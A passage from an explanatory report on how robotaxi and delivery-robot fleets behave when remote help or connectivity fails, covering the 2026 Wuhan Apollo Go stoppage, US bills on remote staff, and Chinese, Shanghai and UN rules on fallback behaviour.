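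State senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would go much further. It would require at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis at all times, and all remote staff would have to work in the United States and hold a California driving licence. Companies would have to move a drivable car that was blocking a lane within five minutes and get their technicians to the scene of an accident within ten. The bill had passed one committee by eight votes to three before the Judiciary Committee considered it in April 2026. According to the committee's analysis, the blackout stalled "thousands" of Waymo cars, but only 829 were in the affected area.

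A ratio of one remote assistant to three cars would have prevented the queue in the earlier blackout calculation. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have 333 assistants, and only about 200 would be busy even if each request took three minutes. On an ordinary day, if each car sent one 30-second request an hour, about eight of the 333 would be busy at any moment. Employing that many people for a rare event would be enormously expensive, and reducing requests or withdrawing cars earlier could achieve much the same result. Driverless car companies oppose the bill and call its ten-minute rule arbitrary, since heavy traffic or a remote stretch of highway could make it impossible to meet.

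Its reporting requirement would be much cheaper. Companies would have to give the DMV and the CPUC monthly figures on how often remote staff or technicians exercised control of a vehicle, and the agencies would publish them. This is close to what Markey requested, but the word "control" creates a loophole. Nearly every company insists that its remote assistants never control the vehicle, so it could report zero no matter how often they gave advice.

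### Federal proposals

The United States has no general federal standard for remote staff, though Zoox is a partial exception. The NHTSA exemption that lets Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads expressly permits remote assistance and includes training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could attach similar conditions to other exemptions, but a company such as Waymo that uses cars with ordinary controls may not need an exemption.

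On 31 March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote staff, and his office announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for staff location and qualifications, latency, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. A latency limit would do little to prevent another traffic jam during a blackout unless it also covered the time a car waits for a remote worker to respond.

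An earlier bill, Markey's AV Safety Data Act, may be more useful for studying fleet stalls. Introduced in January 2026, it would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stops and certain injuries to NHTSA. Regulators could use the mileage and stop data to compare how often different fleets get stuck. They would still need the length and cause of each stop to tell a network failure from a shortage of staff.

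Representative Kevin Mullin, who introduced the House version of that bill in 2025, proposed another in July 2026. Supporters say the new bill would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a bill that would let the Transportation Secretary set requirements for the trucks' remote assistants and remote drivers. The Trump administration is preparing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

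The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would create a national framework for driverless vehicles. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined would override state and local rules on these vehicles, which could undo some of what California has done. It would also allow certain vehicles to have no manual controls, while SB 1246 would require an emergency steering wheel. Any of these federal bills that Congress has not passed before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

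## The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026 and the rules that followed

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Some stopped in live lanes of elevated roads, and other vehicles hit several of them from behind. Nobody has published a confirmed cause, but the evidence points to Baidu's servers or the cars' connection to them. This differs from San Francisco three months earlier, where cars waited because too few staff were free to answer them.

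Wuhan was Apollo Go's showcase city. Baidu began fully driverless paid rides there in August 2022, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, announced that the Wuhan cars had broken even, meaning that fares covered the direct cost of running each car, not that the service as a whole made money.

### The evening of 31 March

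Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars may have stopped somewhat earlier, because people had to notice them before reporting them.

Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic police officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. A later Chinese article puts the number at 80 to 100. A computer-generated summary beside Caixin Global's report puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If the fleet was still roughly that size, these counts would mean that most of it did not stop in traffic. Many cars may have been parked or charging, the fault may have affected only some of them, or the officer's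 count may have been far too low. Baidu has not published how many cars were in service that night.

The stopped cars sat on main roads and elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing, some in the fast lane, according to TechNode, a technology news site. They caused several rear-end collisions, but police reported no injuries.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes the experience of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed his trip as active, and nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system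 responded. The journey took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. As compensation, Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

A second passenger fared better. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a Red Star News account in which the car juddered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a driving system fault and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, a customer service worker answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out.

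Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system ended the call each time. It took more than 20 calls to reach the hotline, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Other passengers gave up on Apollo Go and called the police. Officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, towing the cars away and freeing the passengers, all of whom were out by the early hours of 1 April.

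At least one SOS call in these accounts connected quickly. If it used the car's own mobile connection, that car's radio link had not failed completely. But the call may have used a separate telephone channel, and a connection that carries a phone call may not carry driving data.

Lu's car drove off the carriageway once the SOS system responded, so its motor, steering and brakes were working and it had somewhere to go. Either a remote worker prompted it to move or its connection came back. In both cases, the car was physically able to leave a fast road but stayed on it for much of two hours because it was waiting for a prompt or a connection.

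### What police confirmed and what others inferred

In a notice early on 1 April, Wuhan's traffic police gave a suspected "system failure" as the preliminary explanation and said the investigation was continuing. The phrase could cover a crashed server, a broken data line or faulty software in the cars.

Apollo Go's customer service told a passenger that there was a network fault, and the automated message in Lu's car gave the same explanation. These are the closest thing to a Baidu statement on the cause. But the call-centre worker may have known only what was in a script, and "network" might mean a mobile carrier's network or Baidu's own.

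Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Jiemian News that so many cars stopping at once suggested a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's computers. He thought this more likely than a failure of the driving software. His argument rules out separate faults in a hundred cars, but it is weaker against a shared software error, because all the cars of one model can run the same program and a bad update or map file could stop them together. FintecDaily mentions earlier problems of this kind: several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan and blocked traffic in July 2024, and a map fault interrupted the service the following month.

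By July, the press was presenting the communication theory as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Analysts quoted by TechNode in April had been more careful, suggesting that either a cloud communication problem or an algorithm flaw might have set off a "safe stop".

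An unnamed industry insider told The Paper that the cars had probably run a safety self-check and stopped by design, much as Waymo's cars had in San Francisco. The comparison is loose, because Waymo's cars were mainly waiting for staff, while Apollo Go's seem to have stopped because something they relied on stopped responding.

A failed fleet server, or a failed data line into it, best fits most of the evidence. The cars stopped in several parts of the city at about the same time, while passengers' phones still worked. Lu's app showed an active trip, which is weak evidence against this explanation unless the booking service ran on separate computers or the phone was showing old information. The second passenger's screen showed a message attributing the stop to the driving system, but a car might show such a message whenever it stops unexpectedly.

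As of early December 2026, neither Baidu nor Wuhan appears to have published the cause of the failure. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities had begun to investigate the cause and would publish their findings. Baidu did not reply to Reuters or Bloomberg in April, or to questions that a Chinese news outlet sent in late August. FintecDaily noted on 5 September that the company had still not disclosed what caused the failure or how it had fixed it. San Francisco's regulators at least obtained a count of stops from Waymo and a description of how its cars behaved.

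### Why the same stop is safer for one car than for a hundred

Stopping can be a reasonable response when a car loses its connection. The operator can't see where the car is, talk to its passengers, send it road closures or move it at the request of police. The lost connection may also be the first sign of a deeper electrical fault or a cyberattack. On a quiet street, a stopped car with its hazard lights on is a nuisance that a field crew can clear in a few minutes.

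An elevated road is a much worse place to stop. A driver at 80 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop. A driver following a van at night may not see a stationary car in time if the van changes lanes at the last moment.

The number of cars adds a different problem, which a safety analysis of a single car can miss. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars running day and night, each car loses its connection about once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, and then blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a crew moves it. The fleet has about 876 such stops a year, or two or three a day. Two cars are stuck at once for only about five hours a year, so a couple of crews can handle nearly all of the stops.

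If a server fault also stops all 100 cars for two hours once a year, it adds 200 hours of blocked lanes to the 292 from scattered stops. A regulator who looked only at the yearly totals would underestimate the server fault, because all 200 of its hours fall on one evening, when the city needs a hundred crews at once and traffic jams slow down the ones it has. Even without traffic delays, ten crews that need 20 minutes per car would take more than three hours to clear the roads.

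A server failure that stops the cars can also cut them all off from the remote staff who would normally help. All the passengers call the hotline at once, so even those with a working phone can't get through.

A car that loses its connection cannot detect whether the rest of the fleet has lost it too, so its response has to be acceptable even if every other car does the same thing. Stopping in the lane does not meet that standard on a busy expressway. Driving to the next exit or lay-by and stopping there would meet it more often, provided that the sensors are working and the stored map shows where to go. Zhu similarly told Jiemian News that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as the Cruise crash of October 2023 showed, although that car had hit someone just before it pulled over.

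### From the suspension to the partial return

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. Customer service also told Jiemian News that operations had resumed, but later accounts agree that the suspension lasted for months. In early July most of the cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks, according to 凤凰网科技's July article.

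*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a late-April Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes the national government's response, citing people familiar with the matter. Three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their own schemes and monitor safety more closely. China had also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities.

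Existing services elsewhere stayed on the road during the freeze. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide both told Bloomberg that their cars were running normally. But they also needed permits to expand, so Baidu's failure restricted their growth too. China had frozen approvals once before, for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

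*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that China was authorising robotaxis again. The government lifted the freeze after about three months without any published explanation of what had gone wrong in Wuhan, so outsiders can't tell whether other fleets share the weakness.

Apollo Go's cars reappeared in Wuhan at the start of August. Residents could book them in three districts, Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone, all away from the busiest central streets. Users in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian placed orders and waited a long time without getting a car.

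On 18 August Apollo Go also changed the risk notice in its booking app. According to FintecDaily, the notice lists network faults, interrupted communications, cyberattacks and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a car. The notice may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but it does not help a driver who runs into a stopped robotaxi.

It is unclear how far the service has recovered since then. On 27 November, 虎嗅网 reported that Wuhan authorities had told a resident that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. This seems to conflict with the rides in August, but those may have been part of a limited trial, or Apollo Go may have cut back again. In its third-quarter results, published on 16 November, Baidu reported that Apollo Go was in 30 cities worldwide but did not mention Wuhan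 in its robotaxi news.

### What new rules demand when a link fails

China issued a national standard for driverless vehicles in July 2026, and Shanghai followed with local measures in October. A United Nations regulation is close to taking effect. All three allow a vehicle to stop when it loses communication, and none appears to require it to continue to its destination.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the car must do when communication or remote assistance fails |
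|---|---|---|
| GB 44721-2026 (China) | Issued, in force from 1 July 2027 | Handle the situation with its on-board system, according to a report on the June draft; no fixed stopping place |
| Shanghai measures | In force since 30 October 2026 | Enter a minimal-risk mode after a fault; the consultation draft also required the ability to change lanes |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before late January 2027 | Fall back to a "mitigated risk condition" where necessary; the manufacturer has to justify its approach |

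### The national standard, GB 44721-2026

GB 44721-2026, issued on 30 July 2026, is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that manufacturers must build safety systems for the whole process before they put such vehicles on the road.

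According to 凤凰网科技, under the draft submitted for approval in June, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself and must not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance.

Such a clause would have mattered to Lu, because a car that waits in a fast lane until somebody answers is relying on remote assistance to resolve the problem. But the manufacturer could argue that it is "reasonable" for a car to continue to the next exit, pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane.

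According to the reference list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the standard also aims for safety at least equal to that of a qualified and attentive driver. Such a driver would not stop in the fast lane of an elevated road because a phone had lost its signal. An inspector who applied this comparison strictly would have to reject the behaviour seen in Wuhan, at least for cars whose sensors and brakes still work. But the comparison concerns how well one vehicle drives, so an inspector might not consider what happens when a hundred stop together.

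An earlier draft from February, described in Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), was more specific about Level 3 cars. If the human driver did not respond to a request to take over, the system had to carry out a minimal risk strategy, which could move the car to a place where it would not hinder traffic and stop it there. This comes closest to requiring cars to stop outside traffic, but it addresses an inattentive driver rather than a lost connection, and a robotaxi has no driver who could take over.

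### Shanghai's measures

Shanghai's measures apply to cars that companies are still testing or running as demonstrations. Commercial services must also use vehicles that have met the national entry requirements. Three city departments issued the final text on 27 October 2026, and it expires in October 2031.

Under Article 15, a driverless car that develops a fault must respond in a way that minimises risk. If it can't move, the operator has to send staff to it within 15 minutes. The earlier consultation draft, the Shanghai economy and informatisation commission's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, had allowed two hours. The 15-minute limit applies to when staff are sent rather than when they arrive, so a crew that left after 14 minutes and was then delayed by traffic might comply.

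A fifteen-minute limit is hard to meet when many cars stall at once. If each worker can attend to only one car in that time, an operator with 100 stalled cars needs 100 workers on standby. Few companies would pay for that, so the limit gives them a strong reason to design cars that can move out of the way by themselves.

Article 20 generally requires one remote safety officer per car. With approval, an operator may go down to one officer for every three cars, the same ratio as in California's SB 1246. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, also adopted that ratio as a minimum in September. If remote officers couldn't reach the cars in Wuhan, such ratios would have helped much less there than in San Francisco.

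The consultation draft paid more attention to the communication links. Before connected testing began, operators had to check the quality of mobile coverage in the test area with the network carriers, and also check the remote platform and backup systems. They also needed a backup control link. The draft did not specify how independent the two links had to be, and a backup that connected to the same server would not have protected Apollo Go from a server failure.

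The draft's technical annex required the car to switch to minimal-risk mode immediately if the system developed a fault or left its permitted operating conditions. The car had to be able to change lanes in this mode, which would let it move from the fast lane to the edge of the road. But the draft did not require a lane change every time, so a car that stopped in its lane could still comply.

The draft also left open whether a lost connection counts as a fault. A car might be allowed to keep driving unless the company had listed network coverage among its operating conditions. Another clause could be read as requiring the car to stop, because operators had to halt their activities when a car's monitoring data became abnormal, and a car without a connection would send no monitoring data. Yet the draft also required cars to store data on board when transmission failed, which makes most sense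 if they may keep moving for at least a while.

Article 25 of the final measures requires operators to suspend operations and report to the authorities after certain serious crashes or events. The draft's list included events with an impact on society, which would probably cover a hundred stopped cars. The draft gave operators 24 hours to report the event and five days to submit an analysis. The public would not necessarily see either document.

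Other Chinese rules rely on remote control but do not solve the problem of a lost connection. Chongqing's law, in force since 1 November 2026, allows a remote safety officer to take over a car through a cloud platform, but this would not work if the platform failed. A proposed revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law would hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system is on, unless they can prove that the system was not involved. A manufacturer whose car blocked a lane might argue that the operator's server was to blame. Separate local rules cover driverless delivery vehicles.

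### UN Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be adopted and take effect six months after that date. The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement that neither China nor the United States has joined, but a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for such countries. China's industry ministry says that GB 44721-2026 covers all the core technical requirements of the companion text and adds its own.

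The regulation relies less on fixed tests than the Chinese standard does. Japan's representative explained that it depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and auditors check their safety management (UN News, 2026).

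The manufacturer would therefore have to explain what its car does when it loses its connection and why that is safe enough. The regulation's term for the outcome is a "mitigated risk condition", which serves much the same purpose as SAE International's "minimal risk condition". A manufacturer could defend stopping in the lane much more easily on a slow street than on an expressway. It might also have to consider a whole fleet stopping at once, depending on how thoroughly the approval authority questions its safety case.

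The draft's provisions on remote staff are unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version. According to the proposal, the draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. Without the added definitions, a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about which kind of remote help the car should be able to operate without.

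A non-binding guidance document is meant to close some of these gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes wording proposed for this guidance, which treats "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing. In both, the system gets help with tactical decisions, such as whether to pass an obstacle, but performs the whole driving task throughout. This matches SAE International's definition of remote assistance. It also implies that the car should still be able to control itself when the help stops, but not that it can decide what to do next.

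The experts also did not explain how different kinds of systems should fall back to a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that they had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate. A UN working party adopted the guidance in September 2026, and a revised version went to the main vehicle forum in November, with final adoption due in 2027. China, the United States, the European Union and others have proposed another round of work on both regulations, with the last draft amendments due by January 2029.

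## Delivery robots and their remote operators, 2017–2026

People at first steered some delivery robots over the mobile network, and software gradually took over. Robotaxis, by contrast, grew out of vehicles that raced without outside help, and companies added remote staff later. When the signal drops, a robot that depends on a remote driver can only stop, while one that steers itself may be able to continue.

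### From remote steering to remote supervision

Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, began with remote driving. In about 2022 its chief executive, Zach Rash, told AutoFutures that there was "no need to wait for full self-driving" before offering a useful service. He argued that companies focused on autonomy could run only small fleets in controlled spaces. Coco had an on-time rate of 97 per cent, so the mobile connection must have been good enough for remote driving most of the time.

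Kiwibot tried a mixture of software and human supervision in four US cities in 2021. Each city was to get up to ten robots and one supervisor, according to Robotics and Automation News (2021). In Pittsburgh, the company never ran more than three robots at once (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, *Sharing the Sidewalk*, 2023). At first an operator stayed near the robots, and later only a remote operator monitored them.

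Pittsburgh residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot sent its robots on another 1,400 simulated deliveries, empty. The conditions were fairly easy, because the company kept the robots indoors during heavy rain and snow, and many routes used wide or quiet pavements. Even so, during 25 hours of observation, the researchers several times saw a robot stuck on an obstacle such as a crack in the pavement, and neither the software nor the remote operator could free it. A Kiwibot employee sometimes came to help, and once a passer-by lifted the robot out.

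The Knight Foundation, which funded the four pilots, reported more than 3,000 completed trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents in *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology*. However, Weinberg and colleagues list two collisions in Pittsburgh alone, one with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. The foundation may not have counted a seated customer as a pedestrian.

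Serve Robotics, which grew out of a project that the delivery company Postmates began in 2017, had more than 2,000 pavement robots at the end of 2025. Its annual report for that year, *Form 10-K*, describes remote supervisors who follow the fleet by video over the mobile network. They can help at road crossings or when a robot can't find a way forward. Since 2022, Serve's robots have been able to drive in some places without a supervisor watching their movement, so one person can oversee several deliveries at once. If a supervisor's command would put a robot at risk of a collision, the robot should override it and stop.

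Serve says it still employs remote operators because a mostly automated robot with occasional human support is much quicker and cheaper to develop than a fully autonomous one, "especially when it comes to high consequence safety-critical decisions". Crossing a road is the obvious example, since the robot otherwise stays on the pavement.

Starship Technologies' robots work on many university campuses and in European towns. The company surveys each delivery area in advance and lets its robots cross roads only at places it has already mapped, according to its *Robots and road users* (2022). Each robot's sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and the robot waits until it judges the road safe.

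Coco has since moved in the same direction, presenting its new model, Coco 2, in February as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy" (Coco Robotics, 2026). Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reports that the robot no longer relies on remote drivers, though human workers still help to track congested areas. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that people also monitor the delivery robots in Chicago, where both Coco and Serve operate, and can step in when a robot has trouble. "Full autonomy" therefore seems to mean that people don't routinely steer the robot but may still help it.

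### How much human attention a delivery needs

Starship Technologies says in *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?* that its robots are "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". Electro Optics describes the assistants as on standby and the robots as more than 99 per cent autonomous. The two descriptions are compatible if each assistant watches many robots and acts only when one has a problem. Both date from when Starship had completed about four million deliveries, so they may not fit its current fleet.

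Starship's robots were making more than 140,000 road crossings a day at the time. Having a person watch each crossing for 20 seconds would have taken about 780 hours of work a day, or 97 eight-hour shifts. A large company could employ that many people, but it would struggle to recover the cost from delivery fees.

A robot described as 99 per cent autonomous may also need more human help than the figure suggests. If the figure refers to distance, a robot on a two-kilometre trip could need help for 20 metres, enough to cross one wide road or two narrow ones. It might drive itself along every pavement and still need a person's help at every road crossing.

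Serve Robotics has not published how often its robots need remote help, as BTW Media points out. The company reported a delivery completion rate of 99.8 per cent in its results for 2025, but a delivery counts as completed no matter how many times a supervisor helped the robot.

| Company | Period | Who handles road crossings | Robots per remote worker | Travel without human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
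| Kiwibot | 2021 (history) | Unclear | Up to 10 planned, at most 3 active in Pittsburgh | Unclear |
| Starship | About 2022–2023 (history) | On-board software, at places mapped in advance | Unclear | More than 99 per cent |
| Serve | 2025–2026 | On-board software, with remote help when needed | Several deliveries at once | Not disclosed |
| Coco | 2026 | On-board software in Coco 2; remote drivers in its early service | Several, as an aim | Unclear |

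Labour costs give companies a strong reason to reduce this help. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, which draws on an interview with two Coco executives, reports that Coco wants each operator to manage several robots and can hand control to a person in under 300 milliseconds. That figure covers the technical switch, but the robot may also have to wait for a free operator. In Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, Coco gives the example of one person watching ten robots, and says it is "not usable" if one robot stalls and adds five minutes to the other orders.

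How much a stuck robot delays the others depends on how often they need a worker's help. Suppose each of ten robots makes six road crossings in a half-hour trip, and a person has to watch each crossing for 20 seconds. The crossings require 20 minutes of attention every half hour, which one worker can give as long as they don't coincide too often. If the worker then spends five minutes on a stuck robot, most of the other nine will reach a road and have to wait. If the robots can cross by themselves, only the stuck robot's order is late.

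Waymo's cars in San Francisco had the same problem on a much larger scale. A delivery company notices it sooner because a five-minute delay makes a hot meal worse and may lead to a refund. These delays give the company a daily incentive to reduce requests for remote help, whereas blackouts are rare.

### Stoppages on the pavement

On Monday 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots clogged a pavement in Chicago, where a runner filmed them. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that had made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). It is unclear how many robots were involved or how long they stood there.

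Like the fleet stalls in San Francisco and Wuhan, the Chicago incident had a shared cause. But Coco's explanation points to faulty instructions rather than a lost signal, so a better mobile connection would not have prevented it.

Obstacles can also hold up several robots at once. The Star (2022) describes a group of Starship robots at the University of California, Los Angeles, that could not get round a pile of discarded electric scooters. Bystanders moved the scooters and became irritated when the robots still did not move. The robots were waiting for people to stop walking back and forth in front of them. In Estonia, heavy snow trapped many robots during a four-day study cited by Weinberg and colleagues, and pedestrians freed some of them.

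It is unclear how often a lost signal, a server failure or a power cut stops delivery robots. Passers-by can't easily tell when this has happened, because robots also stand still for ordinary reasons. Observers for *Robots Among Us*, a San José State University study, often saw robots stop. A reporter for Axios' *Food delivery robots are chilling on Atlanta sidewalks* (2025) found a Serve robot right in front of a smart rubbish bin and could not tell whether it was stuck.

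A robot without a signal may also stand still for half an hour without anyone reporting it, because it rarely blocks a traffic lane and has no passengers to call the police. Waymo published its count of long stops only after a state regulator had questioned it about the December blackout, and a late food delivery is unlikely to prompt such questions. Cities that issue permits for delivery robots could still require operators to record the time, place and cause of every long stop, since the companies already track their robots' positions.

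Serve warns its investors about failures that could affect many robots at once. Outside companies provide some of its remote piloting, partly from centres abroad. A power failure, internet congestion or increased latency could disrupt their work, leaving robots without a remote pilot even where the mobile signal is perfect. Serve also warns that losing access to essential outside software or networks could halt its entire fleet. When it filed the report, it had seen no material effects from disruptions at its suppliers and service providers.

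In 2025 Serve bought Phantom Auto, whose technology provides low-latency connections. These may help a supervisor steer a robot smoothly, but the data still has to travel over a mobile network. The robots also have more than one way to report their location, which helps staff find a lost or stolen robot, but a backup tracker doesn't necessarily provide a second link for video and commands.

### Losing the link at a road crossing

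A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but not while crossing a road. At 4 miles per hour, about the speed of Starship's robots, it takes nearly seven seconds to cross a road 12 metres wide.

If the link drops before the robot leaves the pavement, it should normally wait, even if it can judge the traffic by itself, because no remote operator could help if it got stuck halfway across. It should first move back far enough to leave the dropped kerb clear. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship robots in 2019 after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a dropped kerb. The robots apparently waited there to cross, and a robot without a signal might stand there much longer.

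If the link drops when the robot is in the middle of the road, stopping is dangerous. A driver travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 35 metres to react and stop. The robot may be only 60 centimetres tall, so another vehicle can hide it until the last moment. If the robot started crossing on a pedestrian signal, the light will soon change and traffic will start moving towards it.

The robot needs a little over three seconds to cover the remaining six metres. If its sensors still work and the way ahead is clear, it should usually finish crossing. It may have to turn back if a parked van or a group of people blocks the far kerb. Either movement requires onboard software that can steer and detect obstacles. A robot that relied entirely on a remote driver could only stop or repeat its last command, and either could cause a crash.

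A failed handover between masts can interrupt the connection for a second, during which the robot travels less than two metres. If it stopped at every such gap, it would spend more time in the road than if it kept going.

The decision to start crossing therefore has to allow for losing the link on the way. As a rough guide to the limits, a car at 30 miles per hour covers Starship's 90-metre detection range in just under seven seconds, about as long as the robot needs to cross. At 40 miles per hour, the car arrives after five seconds, when the robot still has three metres to go. On faster or wider roads, the robot needs a traffic light, a refuge in the middle or a driver who slows down. Serve's robots cross only at controlled intersections during a "walk" signal, which reduces the risk, but drivers may still turn across the robot's path.

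A failure inside the robot is harder to handle than a lost signal. If a Serve robot's power, electronics or computers fail, a mechanical brake automatically stops it. This is sensible on a pavement or a slope, where the robot might otherwise roll into someone, but in the middle of a road it leaves the robot in front of traffic, and somebody has to carry it away. When only the mobile connection fails, the computers and motors still work, so the robot doesn't have to stop in the road.

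After crossing, the robot should clear the dropped kerb before it stops. It could also continue to the customer if it has stored the route and its software can handle the rest of the pavement alone. Continuing carries some risk even on a pavement. Serve made its robots slow down near bus shelters after crashes in Chicago, where some sensors had difficulty detecting the glass. The robot may also have to cross another road before it reaches the customer.

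Customers open a Serve robot with an app or by entering a code on its touch screen. A robot that arrives without a connection might still be able to hand over the food if it can check the code itself, but not if it needs the server to unlock the lid.

It is unclear how the four companies' robots respond to a lost signal. Coco's remotely driven robots probably had to stop, since their drivers controlled them over the network. Starship's and Serve's robots have the sensors and software needed to finish a crossing without a signal, but a company might still program them to stop.

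Before take-off, a delivery drone needs a stored plan to return to its base or land at a suitable place if the connection fails, and enough charge to get there. It can't wait on the pavement, and hovering uses up its battery. A robot halfway across a road is briefly in a similar position, although its plan can be as simple as reaching the nearest safe kerb.

### Delivery vehicles that use the road

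The advantages of the pavement shrink as robots get faster. Coco 2 can reach 13 miles per hour on streets and in cycle lanes, where the law allows, and Serve's latest robots can reach 11. At 13 miles per hour, a 50-kilogram robot has about 12 times as much kinetic energy as at walking pace, and it travels 1.7 metres during a 300-millisecond handover to a remote driver. If a robot loses its signal and stops in a cycle lane, a cyclist may hit it or swerve into traffic. Coco 2 therefore needs a way to leave the lane without human help.

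Purpose-built delivery vans face this problem on nearly their whole route. Nuro, a California company, developed the R2, a small electric van with no seats or steering wheel and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. In February 2020 NHTSA gave it the first exemption from US safety standards for a driverless vehicle. Nuro changed its business in 2024 and now offers its driving system to other companies.

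In China, companies such as Neolix run low-speed vans without a driver's cab, mainly to carry parcels from depots to local collection points. These vans often repeat the same routes, so their makers could store a safe stopping place for each stretch of road. That is harder to do for a robotaxi that may go anywhere in a city. A van without passengers can wait for hours in a lay-by and inconvenience only the people expecting parcels. If it stops in a traffic lane, however, it blocks traffic as much as a robotaxi would, and a police officer can't get in and drive it away.

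Chinese authorities often regulate delivery robots separately from driverless cars. In 2021, Beijing first allowed delivery vans from Neolix and the internet companies JD.com and Meituan onto public roads in a special zone. Several other places introduced or changed rules in 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

Yantai, a city in Shandong province, has had rules for low-speed driverless vehicles since 1 May 2026. They apply to vehicles at Level 4 or above, including delivery vans, shuttles and street sweepers. The rules cover remote safety officers, speed limits, the testing thresholds operators must meet and the data they must keep after a crash.

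Shenzhen leaves some details to its districts. Pingshan's rules took effect on 28 May and cover operating areas, insurance, speed and supervision. Longgang followed on 20 July with rules for delivery, mobile retail and security vehicles, which must be tested before joining a pilot scheme. Longgang also regulates remote safety oversight and monitoring. A company that runs vans in both districts must follow both sets of rules, even if all its vans depend on the same server.

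But in October Jining, another city in Shandong, deleted an article that had allowed exploratory tests of delivery vehicles outside the normal number-plate system. The change removes the clearest basis for testing such vehicles there, though it does not ban them.

To find out what a van does when a mast or server fails, an inspector would have to disconnect a moving van on a closed course, including at a junction, and check whether it clears the road or stops in it. Having a remote safety officer or testing network coverage does not show this.

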